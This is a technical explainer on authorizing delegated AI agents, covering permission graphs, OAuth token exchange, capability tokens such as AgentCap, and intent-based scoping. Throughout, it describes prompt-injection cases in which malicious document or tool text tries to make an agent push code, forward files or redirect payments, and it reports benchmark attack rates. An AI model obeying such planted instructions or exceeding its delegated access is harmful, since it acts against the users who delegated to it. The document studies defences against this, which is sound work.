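The proof uses the formula's two parts, people and delegated agents. The company's original rules had no agent type, so any agent the formula includes must be in the second part. That part is the overlap of in_scope(o) and delegates(r, o). Membership in the first set gives condition (iii), and membership in the second gives the other two.

For a document inside nested folders, the proof works upwards one folder at a time. An agent may be on the document's list only because it is on the folder's list, and that entry traces back to a person with permission on the folder. That person must also have permission on the document, so the researchers require people to inherit permissions through the same folders as agents.

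The proof also depends on agents having no permissions of their own. If a company used the overlay but also made its bug-sorting bot an ordinary project member, the bot would have access that no person had delegated to it, and the theorem would no longer apply.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the tuples are true. If an intruder adds a false delegation from Alice, the rules will treat it as real.

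### How fast the checks are

The researchers measured how adding agents affected the performance of two of OpenFGA's example applications. One resembles Google Drive, with nested folders, and the other resembles Slack, with many channels in separate workspaces. They built 13 test cases of increasing size and ran 1,000 operations on each, on a computer with a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. In the versions with agents, 80% of operations were checks and 20% were writes. Each write added a delegation, a session and the session's place in a scope.

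| Largest case | Drive-like | Slack-like |
|---|---|---|
| People and agents | 1,000 and 500 | 1,200 and 300 |
| Tuples, including agents | About 786,000 | About 387,000 |
| Median check without agents | 5.3 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Median check with agents | 6.8 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Mean check time, relative to no agents | 2.2 times | 2.16 times |
| Median write | 9.4 ms | 5.2 ms |

A typical check therefore took under 7 milliseconds, far less than a language model needs to choose an action. The mean rose much more than the median, so a minority of checks must have become a lot slower, but the results don't include percentiles that would show how slow. For Zanzibar, Pang and colleagues report a median of about 3 milliseconds at peak and a 99.9th percentile of 93 milliseconds.

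The baseline runs contained only checks, while the runs with agents also contained writes, so some of the slowdown may come from the writes rather than the more complicated rules. The data were synthetic. Delegation chains had at most two further steps after a person's delegation to an agent, and longer chains would require longer searches. The writes only added tuples, so the benchmark did not measure how the system performs when people withdraw many delegations at once. It also did not involve actual AI agents or test the system against attacks.

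### When Alice and Bob share the reader

The theorem guarantees that some person with permission is behind every access, but it might not be the person the agent is working for. This matters for the reader agent because Bob's planner uses it too. Suppose Bob has no permission to view the design document, and his job adds four tuples:

```
(user:bob,           delegatee,  agent:bob-planner)
(agent:bob-planner,  delegatee,  agent:reader)
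(session:s2,         actor,      agent:reader)
(scope:billing,      holder,     session:s2)
```

At 10:45, Bob's planner asks the reader for a summary of the invoice design. The document server runs the same check on the reader as it did for Alice and finds the same path from her. The reader gets the document and can summarize it for Bob.

The researchers describe a session as a run of an agent under one delegation, but their published rules link a session only to the agent and don't record which delegation it runs under. Session s2 puts the reader in scope, and Alice's delegation supplies the permission. The reader would have this permission even if Alice's job had already finished and session s1 had closed, as long as her delegation to the reader had not expired.

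This is another instance of the confused deputy problem, because the graph records what the reader may open but not whose request prompted the attempt. It fits the formal definitions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026).

Putting Alice's and Bob's documents in separate scopes helps only a little. With session s1 closed, the reader would have no session in Alice's scope, and the check would fail. But if both jobs were running, session s1 would put the reader in Alice's scope, and a request for Alice's documents on Bob's behalf would succeed.

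The mix-up can also happen the other way round. Suppose Alice has left the team, Bob has permission to view the document, and the reader is still working on Alice's job. The check should now fail, but it succeeds because of Bob's permission.

### Reading, writing and wider scopes

The basic delegation tuple records only that one party delegates to another, so it doesn't separate reading from writing either. Alice's delegates can view any resource she can view and edit any resource she can edit, provided they are in scope. If the code repository is in the billing scope and the company applies the overlay to editing as well as viewing, the reader could change the code, although the planner asked it only for a summary.

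The researchers' example depends on this distinction. In it, a design document contains a malicious instruction to push a project's code to production. They argue that the agent reading the document can't obey because it has only a "read-oriented delegation". The published rules don't include that kind of delegation, so the refusal would have to come from a separate scope for the repository or an extra condition on the delegation. The model allows conditions, and one that checked the requested action against a list of permitted ones would work.

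The rules don't enforce attenuation of resources either. If the planner has a session only in the billing scope, but somebody opens one for the reader in the scope of the whole company, the reader can open any document that Alice can, including ones the planner can't. The software that creates the sessions has to prevent this. The researchers leave a formal treatment of how delegations narrow to future work.

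### Tying each check to one delegation

These problems have a common cause. The reader is a single point in the graph where Alice's and Bob's delegation chains meet, and a check on the reader can follow either one. The repair is to check the session instead, and to connect it to a person through delegation records, which Alice and Bob don't share. In OpenFGA's language, the main rules might look like this:

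```
type user
  relations
    define delegation: [delegation with not_expired]
    define session: session from delegation

type delegation
  relations
    define child: [delegation with not_expired]
    define run: [session]
    define session: run or session from child

type session
  relations
    define actor: [agent]

type document
  relations
    define viewer: [user]
    define editor: [user]
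    define read_grant: [session]
    define write_grant: [session]
    define agent_can_read: read_grant and session from viewer
    define agent_can_write: write_grant and session from editor
```

For brevity, the sketch leaves out folders, groups and the definition of the expiry condition. Session s1 belongs to the record del-1042, whose parent, del-1041, belongs to Alice. Session s2 leads back only to Bob. The second-to-last line lets a session read a document if the session has a grant to read it and is working for one of its viewers.

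When the reader asks for Alice's document on Bob's behalf, the server checks session s2, and the check fails because s2 has no grant for the document. It would fail even if Bob's planner had obtained one, because Bob is not a viewer. If Alice leaves the team, s1 stops working whether or not Bob has access. Writing with s1 also fails, because the session has only a read grant.

OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* already documents several of these parts. It makes a task, instead of an agent, the subject of each check, and it has separate relations for reading, writing and deleting. The service identifies the requesting agent by adding a temporary tuple that applies only to that check. If the agent isn't assigned to the task, the check fails. The guide uses a second check to confirm that the user has access, whereas the sketch above combines the two checks.

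Separate checks for the user and the tool are easy to get wrong. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* describes a similar model and warns that an agent working for one user shouldn't be able to use a task that another user created. Its rules for calling a tool don't include who started the task, so the example checks the user first. The second check names only the agent and the tool, so an agent with tasks from two users can pass the first check with one task and get access to the tool through the other.

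Under the repaired rules, the reader is still the actor in both sessions, so it could name s1 while working for Bob, perhaps because it followed instructions in a malicious document. The document server therefore needs proof of which session sent the request, such as a separate key for each run that the other run cannot use. The delegation service still has to compare each new grant with the parent's before writing it. If Alice later narrows the planner's access, the service must also update the reader's grants. Nobody has tested this design or measured its speed.

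### What the graph depends on

The graph can protect a resource only if every route to it passes through an enforcement point. The researchers say their protection against malicious instructions holds only under that condition. If the repository still accepts the shared key team-7, an agent that finds the key can reach the document without being checked against the graph.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a single tool call may set off actions in other tools, agents and outside services, each of which needs its own check. They add that a cached result can remain after access to its source ends. If the reader saved its summary of the design document in a shared folder, removing Alice from the billing group wouldn't delete the summary.

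The enforcement point also has to supply accurate information. OpenFGA's example of an expiry condition compares the end time with a current time included in the check request. The request also includes the temporary tuple that identifies the calling agent. If an agent could send its own checks and the service trusted the results, the agent could claim that the time was still 10:42 or that it was a different agent.

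The graph must be available whenever an agent acts. If it goes down, services must either refuse requests or let agents act without checking their permissions, and refusing is safer for important actions. Google kept Zanzibar's availability above 99.999% for three years, but it used more than 10,000 servers. A company that runs OpenFGA on two or three machines should expect its agents to stop working occasionally.

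Finally, software must keep the tuples up to date by adding them when a task starts and deleting them when it ends. Auth0 warns that if the deletion fails, the agent keeps its permissions. An expiry time on every delegation limits how long the agent can keep them. The software that writes tuples needs as much protection as the delegation service.

This is easiest inside one company. The researchers assume a central trust domain that all the agents can reach. An airline's booking service would normally have no access to the graph at Alice's employer, so an agent dealing with the airline has to carry evidence of its authority, such as a signed token that the airline can verify without a lookup.

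## Carrying a delegation between systems in tokens

An outside service can verify a signed token with only the issuer's public key, which it can fetch once and keep. It is less obvious what the token should contain once Alice's authority has passed through several agents.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, has a place for this information. Suppose the planner has an access token from Alice and needs a token for the billing repository:

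1. The planner collects two tokens. The subject token represents Alice, and the actor token represents the planner.
2. It sends both to the authorization server and specifies which service it wants to use and with what scope.
3. The server authenticates the planner and validates both tokens. If Alice's token has a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for her, the server can check that the planner is in it.
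4. If its policy allows the delegation, the server issues a new token.
5. The planner sends the new token to the repository with its request.

With the long official type names left out, the request in step 2 might look like this:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com

grant_type=token-exchange
subject_token=(Alice's access token)
actor_token=(the planner's own token)
resource=https://code.example.com/repos/billing
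scope=repo.read repo.write
```

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "user:alice",
  "scope": "repo.read repo.write",
  "exp": 1796294820,
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/billing-team/alice-planner" }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) field identifies Alice, whose authority the token represents. The "act" (actor) field identifies the planner, which is using that authority. If the planner had sent only Alice's token, the resulting token could only have been for impersonation, with no "act" field. Jones and colleagues warn that without the authentication in step 3, anyone who stole Alice's token could trade it for others.

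The planner now gives the fix to the coding agent and sends it a token. The coding agent exchanges that token for one it can use at the repository, and the server adds a level to the "act" field:

```
"sub": "user:alice",
"scope": "repo.write",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/billing-team/coding-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/billing-team/alice-planner" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest.

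### What the nested actors prove

Under the standard, when the repository decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, which is the coding agent. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only", so the repository can log the planner but may not allow or refuse the write because the planner was involved. If the planner is compromised, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens whose history includes it, because a repository that follows the standard can't reject them for that reason.

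The nesting is also weak evidence that the delegations took place as described. The authorization server writes the whole structure, and Liu and colleagues point out that the planner supplies no proof that it delegated anything. The structure also leaves out the limits at each step. The token shows that the coding agent may write to the repository, but not whether the planner was ever allowed to. According to Reece, a service in another company cannot confirm from such a token that authority narrowed at every step or that the principal stayed the same. The service has to trust that the issuing server checked both.

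That trust may be misplaced. Chiradeep (2026), writing on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group, knew of no mainstream authorization server that validates the integrity of a delegation chain. Chiradeep proposed that servers compare the subject token's intended recipient with the actor, so that, for example, the coding agent could not use a subject token meant for the planner. This would make it harder to combine tokens from unrelated delegations, but the comparison gets complicated when one agent runs as dozens of instances with different identifiers. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each server, and that a standard for chains of actors belongs in a separate document.

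Liu and colleagues' draft, one of several in progress, would put a list of signed delegation records in the same token as the "act" claim. The newest record comes first, and its delegate must match the current actor. The repository would use "act" to decide on the request, and an auditor would use the list to trace how the authority reached that actor.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six methods for preserving an actor chain across successive exchanges. The methods differ in how much of the chain a service sees, from the full list to the current actor alone, and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

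### Three tokens for user, agent and delegation

In RFC 8693, the authorization server vouches for the delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, have the user sign it instead. Their design starts from OpenID Connect, in which an OpenID provider, such as the company's login service, confirms who a user is. Alice logs in, registers her planner with the provider and then delegates to it. The result is three tokens:

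- The user's ID token identifies Alice. It is the same kind of token that ordinary logins already use.
- The agent-ID token identifies the planner. It can also describe the planner's capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorizes the planner to act for Alice. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes.

With invented field names, the delegation token might contain:

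```
{
  "user_id_token":  "sha256:41c9...",
  "agent_id_token": "sha256:e07b...",
  "goal": "Fix wrong totals on invoices",
  "scope": ["repo.read", "repo.write"],
  "exp": 1796320800,
  "revocation": "https://login.example.com/status/del-1041",
  "signature": "(Alice's signature)"
}
```

A service checks Alice's signature, then checks that the hashes match valid tokens for her and for the planner. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching her delegation to a different agent. The agent's description can also be useful. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's basic credentials and misses the evidence in a video. With a description of the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

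The login service could not forge this delegation without Alice's signing key, but that key has to be kept safe. If her planner's software holds it, her signature is little evidence that she approved the delegation. The delegation token also covers only the step from a person to an agent, so the planner would need another format to pass authority to the coding agent.

OpenID usually depends on a central provider, which may be able to log where people's agents go. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed statements that the holder can present without contacting the provider each time and can disclose only in part. They favour combining the two, because OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting where they work.

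### Tokens that can only narrow

With token exchange, the planner must contact the authorization server every time it delegates. Another family of tokens lets the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting anyone.

The idea goes back to macaroons, a 2014 design for cookies with conditions attached. A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of conditions, called caveats, protected by a chain of keyed hashes (HMACs):

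```
h0 = HMAC(service's secret key, identifier)
h1 = HMAC(h0, "document = invoice-design")
h2 = HMAC(h1, "time < 10:56")
```

Suppose the planner has the macaroon that ends in h1. It adds the time limit, computes h2 and gives the reader agent the identifier, the two caveats and h2. The reader could add a third caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the time limit, because that would require h1, which nobody can compute from h2. The service knows the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with the final hash it receives.

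Only a holder of the secret key can verify a basic macaroon, which is awkward when the issuer and the service belong to different companies. Public-key signatures avoid this. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the authorization server gives the planner a delegation token that contains the planner's public key. The planner puts this token inside a new one for the reader, which the planner signs with the matching private key. The new token must not have a wider scope, a later expiry or more recipients than the token inside it, and any limit on further delegation must shrink.

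Li and colleagues' draft also keeps the root principal the same. Only the server's original token may contain a "sub" field, and that field applies to the whole chain. The planner therefore has no field in which to claim that it is acting for Bob instead of Alice. The draft recommends, but does not require, tying the new token to the recipient's key, so that whoever uses the token must prove possession of that key.

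### How AgentCap checks a chain

AgentCap, a prototype from November 2026, applies the same idea to agents' tool calls. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes it as building partly on macaroons. The system sits between an agent and its MCP tools. For each proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a capability token, and a separate gateway checks the token before passing the call on.

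A token is valid for one agent, one action, one resource and one session. It also has an expiry time, a limit on the number of calls and a declared purpose, which must be one the policy allows. The model supplies the purpose, so Suresh and Gao do not treat it as evidence of good behaviour.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must satisfy:

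```
a' = a     r' = r     b' ≤ b     e' ≤ e     d' < d
```

If each token in a chain is no stronger than its parent, none is stronger than the original. The gateway therefore needs to compare only neighbouring tokens. The depth falls at every step, so every chain must end.

The action and resource have to stay exactly the same, which is stricter than attenuation in general. A planner with a token for a whole folder couldn't narrow it to one document. It would have to request a separate token for that document and delegate that.

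The gateway starts with the token that the calling agent presents, the leaf, and works back to the root, which the policy engine signed. In outline:

```
check the leaf against the request:
    agent, action, resource and session match
    the token has not expired and has calls left

for each delegated token, from the leaf towards the root:
    the delegator's signature is valid
    nobody has revoked the token
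    action and resource equal the parent's
    budget and expiry do not exceed the parent's
    remaining depth is smaller than the parent's

check the root:
    nobody has revoked it
    the policy engine's signature is valid

if every check passes, forward the call
```

The gateway repeats all of this on every call and never relies on an earlier result. Suppose the planner has a token to read the design document and delegates it to the reader agent at 10:41. Here is one version that passes and one that fails:

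| | Planner's token (root) | Reader's token, accepted | Reader's token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | read | read | read |
| Resource | invoice-design | invoice-design | invoice-design |
| Session | bug-512 | bug-512 | bug-512 |
| Calls allowed | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Expires | 11:00 | 10:56 | 11:30 |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the reader presents the accepted token at 10:42, the gateway confirms that the token covers the request, has not expired and has calls left. The planner's signature is valid, and the token's limits are within those of the planner's token, since 5 is at most 10, 10:56 is before 11:00 and 0 is less than 1. The policy engine's signature on the planner's token completes the chain, so the gateway allows the call.

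The rejected token also has a genuine signature, but its 11:30 expiry is later than 11:00, so the gateway refuses the call even at 10:42, when neither token has expired. The gateway would also refuse the accepted token if the reader tried to use it in Bob's session, which deals with the confused deputy problem that the shared reader caused in the graph.

If the gateway counts calls separately for each token, the budget rule doesn't limit the total number of calls. The rule compares each child only with its parent, so the planner could use a token that allows ten calls to delegate ten calls to each of three agents. To prevent this, the gateway would have to count all calls made under one root together.

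### What Suresh and Gao measured

Checking a chain takes little time. Over 10,000 runs, the median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 for a chain with three levels. These times exclude network delay between the parts of a real deployment.

In controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao wrote these nine cases, which are the direct evidence for the chain design.

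They also ran two public benchmarks in which malicious text in a tool's output tries to mislead an agent:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | 73.61% and 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0% | 75.68% and 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | 74.10% and 69.92% |
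| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0% | 72.96% and 69.92% |

Delegation between agents probably contributed little to this large reduction. AgentCap also checks where the values in a request came from, which stops attacks that a valid token would let through. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted content, such as a transaction record the agent has just read, AgentCap blocks the payment.

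The results also depend on good policies. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze the policies before the tests. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy had left a field unlabelled or an argument unprotected. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't catch. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each condition ran only once, and nobody tried to design attacks that would get around AgentCap's rules. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run organizations to future work.

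### Transaction Tokens inside one company

To handle one request, the document server may call several other systems, such as a storage service and a search index. It could forward the reader's access token to all of them, but then an intruder in any of them could steal the token. It could instead call them under its own standing authority, but then the calls would not identify the reader.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a third option. The document server's public entry point exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived token about this one request, and every internal service passes that token on unchanged. For the reader's request, it might contain:

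```
{
  "aud": "example.com",
  "txn": "97c1-40ad",
  "sub": "user:alice",
  "req_wl": "docs-gateway.example.com",
  "scope": "document.read",
  "tctx": { "action": "read", "document": "invoice-design" },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "192.0.2.17" },
  "iat": 1796294520,
  "exp": 1796294580
}
```

The "txn" value identifies the transaction in every service's log, and "req_wl" identifies the internal program that requested the token. The "tctx" field holds details that must not change as the token passes between services. A compromised search index could not change "invoice-design" to "payroll" without invalidating the signature.

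It could still reuse the token unchanged. The draft acknowledges this and calls for lifetimes of minutes or less. A service can also store each transaction number and reject repeats, but that is difficult when many copies of the service run without shared memory. A transaction token doesn't prove who the caller is, so the internal services still have to authenticate each other.

The token service can issue a replacement partway through, but the replacement may only reduce what the token permits. It must keep the same transaction number, subject and trust domain, but it may last longer than the original. The first transaction token may also outlast the access token it came from.

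The example identifies Alice but not the reader agent, because the base draft has no required field for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that uses "act" for the agent and keeps "sub" for the principal.

### Crossing into another company

Transaction tokens are valid in only one trust domain. Suppose the coding agent needs current tax rates from a service that another company runs. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing OAuth methods for this case:

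1. The coding agent finds the tax company's authorization server.
2. It asks its own company's server to exchange its current token for a grant addressed to the tax company's server.
3. Its own server signs the grant and returns it.
4. The agent presents the grant to the tax company's server.
5. That server verifies the signature and issues an access token of its own.
6. The agent uses this token to request the tax rates.

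In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds. The draft recommends addressing each grant to a single server, so that the tax company cannot pass it to a third company and get access there as well.

Either server can add, remove or change information, so Alice's name and the list of agents may not reach the tax company. Alice's employer can use this to protect her privacy by replacing her name with a pseudonym. But the draft doesn't define a format for the information that remains, so the tax company may receive no usable history. Liu and colleagues offer their list of signed records as such a format.

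Chaining also requires that the two companies already trust each other's servers. The tax company has to record which public keys belong to Alice's employer and what that employer may request. This setup is manageable with a regular supplier, but not when an agent approaches fifty unfamiliar shops.

Reece's draft deals with that open-ended case. It sets out ten requirements for delegation between organizations and deliberately proposes no mechanism. A service should be able to verify a chain from a company it has no specific agreement with, without contacting that company during the request. Reece separates obtaining an unknown company's keys from knowing that they belong to that company. A public directory could supply the keys, but confirming whose they are always requires an initial act of trust. This is needed only once, because the company can sign its later keys with its earlier ones.

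Some of the other requirements would change what the token must carry. The decision must depend on both the agent's delegated authority and the principal's own rights, so a chain that shows only what the agent may do is not enough. It must also be possible to require fresh human approval for certain actions, such as the coding agent's write to the main branch. No agent along the chain may remove that requirement, and evidence of one approval must not authorize a second write.

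The proposals are at very different stages:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693 | Published IETF standards-track document since January 2020 |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues, version 17 | In the queue for publication as an RFC in August 2026 |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues, version 11 | OAuth working group draft, with group consensus in August 2026; expires 31 January 2027 |
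| Reece, version 02 | Individual draft; expires 4 March 2027 |
| Prasad and colleagues, version 01 | Individual draft; expires 17 December 2026 |
| Raut, version 02 | Individual draft; expired 23 November 2026 |
| Li and colleagues, version 01 | Individual draft; expired 3 September 2026 |

A company that wants to build on settled specifications can therefore exchange tokens now, and will probably soon have a standard for doing so across domains. The methods that would let an outside service verify every step of a delegation chain are still individual proposals.

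### Looking up a delegation or carrying the proof

A service can look up a delegation in a live record, such as the authorization graph, or verify a signed proof that arrives with the request.

| | Looking up a live record | Carrying signed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Includes recent changes, unless a cache is out of date | Describes the delegation as it was at issue |
| Availability | Fails if the record store is unreachable | Works with stored keys until the token expires |
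| Privacy | The record keeper learns about each use | The service may see the people and agents in the chain |
| Token size | Small, since a reference is enough | Can grow with each delegation |
| Trust between companies | The service needs access to the other company's records | The service needs the other company's genuine public key |

Reece favours carried proof between organizations. If the tax service had to contact Alice's employer on every call, calls would take longer, an outage at the employer would stop them, and the employer would learn where and when its agents were working.

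Creating the proof can have similar drawbacks. Chiradeep notes that if an authorization server approves every delegation, each one adds a round trip, and a server outage stops all agents from delegating to each other. Signed receipts that a service can check offline avoid a later lookup but make tokens bigger and more complicated.

Tokens can become too large in practice when each one contains the previous one, as in the design by Li and colleagues. Suppose every delegation adds 600 bytes of content and about 150 bytes for the header and signature. The usual JWT encoding makes the content a third longer and re-encodes the inner tokens at every level. One token would take about 950 bytes, a chain of three about 3,900 and a chain of five over 9,000. Many web servers reject an HTTP header longer than about 8,000 bytes by default. Most chains would probably stay under that limit, and a more compact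 encoding would help.

The main objection to carried proof is that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it. If Alice leaves the billing team at 10:50, the graph changes at once, but a token issued at 10:42 still lists her and the old scope. Token exchange does not fix this. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, so a later change to the original token need not affect the new one.

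One response is to make tokens expire quickly. If tokens last five minutes and the authorization server checks the live record before each renewal, the information in a token is never more than five minutes old. Alice's delegation to her planner lasts from 10:38 to 18:00, so the planner could need almost 90 tokens for a single service. The service can still verify each token without a lookup, but the planner now needs the authorization server every few minutes.

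The other option is to put only a reference in the token, such as "del-1042", and have the service look up the record. OAuth already has a method for this, token introspection, in which a service sends a token to the authorization server and gets back its current status and contents. The response can include the same "act" field as a signed token. A reference keeps the token small and reveals almost nothing to anyone who intercepts it, but every call is again delayed, dependent on the server and visible to the employer.

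A service can use different methods for different requests. The tax service could accept a signed token for reading public tax rates, where a few minutes of outdated authority would do little harm, and look up the live record before it files a tax return. AgentCap also combines the two methods. Its signed tokens carry the action, resource and limits, but the gateway needs current information to check whether somebody has revoked a token and how many calls remain.

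## Granting an agent only what its task needs

Whether a system looks up the delegation or checks a signed proof the agent carries, it enforces only the limits set in the delegation. If Alice gives the coding agent more access than the bug fix needs, both methods will allow the extra access.

Companies usually grant access through standing roles. A developer role has to cover every job a developer might do, so an agent with that role can change all of the team's repositories even when its task is to fix one invoice. If the company instead grants access through a delegation for one task, the agent has no access before the task starts and loses it when the task ends.

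### Counting what the agent can reach

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that:

- the team has 12 repositories, the key team-7 opens them all, and the team replaces the key every 90 days
- Alice can open 400 repositories and documents in total, and an agent that uses her login keeps the session for 8 hours
- the delegation for bug 512 gives the coding agent one repository for one hour

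| Coding agent's access | Resources in reach | Hours of exposure | Resource-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key team-7 | 12 | 2,160 | 25,920 |
| Alice's full rights | 400 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Delegation for bug 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, which is a crude measure because it treats the payroll and a practice repository as equal. If a malicious document misleads the agent during the hour of work, Alice's full rights are the most dangerous because they give access to the most. If a thief copies the credential, the shared key is probably worse because it may work for another three months.

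The access an agent needs also depends on the plan it chooses, so Zhou and Zhang want it to look for a plan that fits the access it already has:

```
choose a plan π that is good enough for the goal,
such that A(π) ⊆ G
```

Here A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, and G is the set already granted. If no adequate plan fits within G, the agent can request a specific addition. Zhou and Zhang also suggest granting access in stages. The coding agent might start with permission only to read the repository, then request write permission once it has found the bug.

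### Who sets the scope

The simplest method is for Alice to choose the permissions herself. She knows what she wants done but may not know which files or tools the job will involve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. The 2026 paper compares user-written rules with approval of each action and with automated review.

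A company can instead write a template for each common kind of task. Its "bug fix" template might let an agent read and write in one repository for four hours but require approval for writes to the main branch. Alice would fill in only the repository's name. Security staff can check the template once and reuse it many times. But a template suits only the tasks its writers expected, and they may widen it each time somebody needs an exception.

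In the third option, a language model translates Alice's request into permissions. This takes the least work from her and can handle unusual tasks, but the model may misinterpret the request.

### Translating a request into permissions

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting the task, such as "draft a financial report", and limiting the resources, such as which folders the agent may open. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits. Ordinary software can enforce these without interpreting language, and they still hold if somebody tricks the agent.

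In a proposal by South and colleagues, a user writes that an agent may use the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. A model turns this into formal rules that list the project's resources and deny access to "financials2023". The user then corrects the rules if necessary and approves them. This review helps only if the user knows the folders well enough to notice what the rules omit, such as a second financial folder with a less obvious name. South and colleagues leave testing the model's translation to future work.

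Jordan Potti, a security researcher, describes a system that normally skips the review in *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, a post in the newsletter Fragile Security. Potti calls it Intent-Based Access Control, a name that Subramaniam and Krishnan (2024), in *Intent-Based Access Control*, had already used for a system that writes database permissions. Suppose a user asks Potti's system to email Bob a summary of a meeting report:

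1. A separate call to a language model, the intent parser, reads the user's message and address book. It does not see the report.
2. The parser lists the permissions the request needs:

```
contacts:lookup#bob
file:read#/docs/meeting-notes.pdf
email:send#bob@company.com
```

3. The system stores these as tuples in OpenFGA.
4. The agent starts work, and OpenFGA checks each tool call against the tuples.
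5. If no tuple matches, the system blocks the call. It can also ask the user to add the permission.

If the report contains an instruction to forward it to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but no tuple allows email to that address. The company can also permanently ban actions such as running shell commands, and these bans override anything the parser grants.

The system has two modes. Strict mode grants only what the user explicitly requested, while permissive mode adds steps the request seems to imply. Potti tested both on AgentDojo with 40 user tasks and six kinds of attack:

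| Mode | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 240 of 240 | 33.3% |
| Permissive | 237 of 240 | 65.8% |

The three successful attacks used permissions that were too broad, such as permission to email anyone. Most of strict mode's failures came from missing steps, such as searching for a file before reading it, and Potti estimates that strict mode's completion rate would be about 80% if users approved these steps. The parser adds about 5.5 seconds to each request, and each check takes about 9 milliseconds.

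*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and controls the values in each call. In its system, every service receives the user's task and works out which call to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of that balance. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but questions one of $101. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it.

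The drawback is that each service must be able to interpret the task and may learn more about it than its own part requires. For example, the bank would see why the customer wanted the payment if the request included the reason.

### When the translation is wrong

The published tests of translation are encouraging but fairly easy. Sharma and colleagues tried 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls with a changed value, a substituted tool or a skipped condition. Their system accepted all the tasks and blocked all the bad calls, and four models made no errors on the AgentDojo cases. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous, and they expect some errors on more complex tasks. Subramaniam and Krishnan report high overall performance on database benchmarks, where the tables and permitted operations are already well defined.

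Ordinary requests are vaguer. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) gives the example of a lab member who writes, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm." The system has to work out that this means access to service 107, a controller in a different lab. In their slides *From Scopes To Intent*, Hingnikar and Aguiar call inferring a user's intent "NOT a solved problem". Both work at Okta, which sells authorization software, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

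Permissions that are too broad are harder to notice than permissions that are too narrow, which make the agent stop or ask for more. The error may stay hidden until somebody misuses the extra access. If the parser turned "fix the wrong totals on invoices" into permission to write to every repository, the coding agent could finish the job without Alice noticing the extra access.

Keeping untrusted documents away from the parser makes it harder to manipulate, but untrusted content can still reach it. If Alice pastes a stranger's bug report into her request, the parser reads it. An address book that automatically adds people who email her could also contain an attacker's address. Translation gives less protection further down the chain, where the planner writes the request to the coding agent after reading documents of its own. Attenuation still limits the coding agent to what Alice gave the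 planner.

### Rich Authorization Requests

However Alice's company sets the scope, it needs a way to express it to a service. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "repo.write", with no standard place for the name of the repository. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form:

```
"authorization_details": [
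  {
    "type": "code_repository",
    "locations": ["https://code.example.com"],
    "identifier": "billing",
    "actions": ["read", "write"],
    "branch": "fix-512"
  }
]
```

The "type" field is required and determines what the other fields mean. The standard suggests common fields such as "locations" and "actions", and each service can define its own, such as "branch" here. The authorization server can show these details to Alice and grant all or part of the request. It then gives the repository the approved details, either in the access token or when the repository looks the token up.

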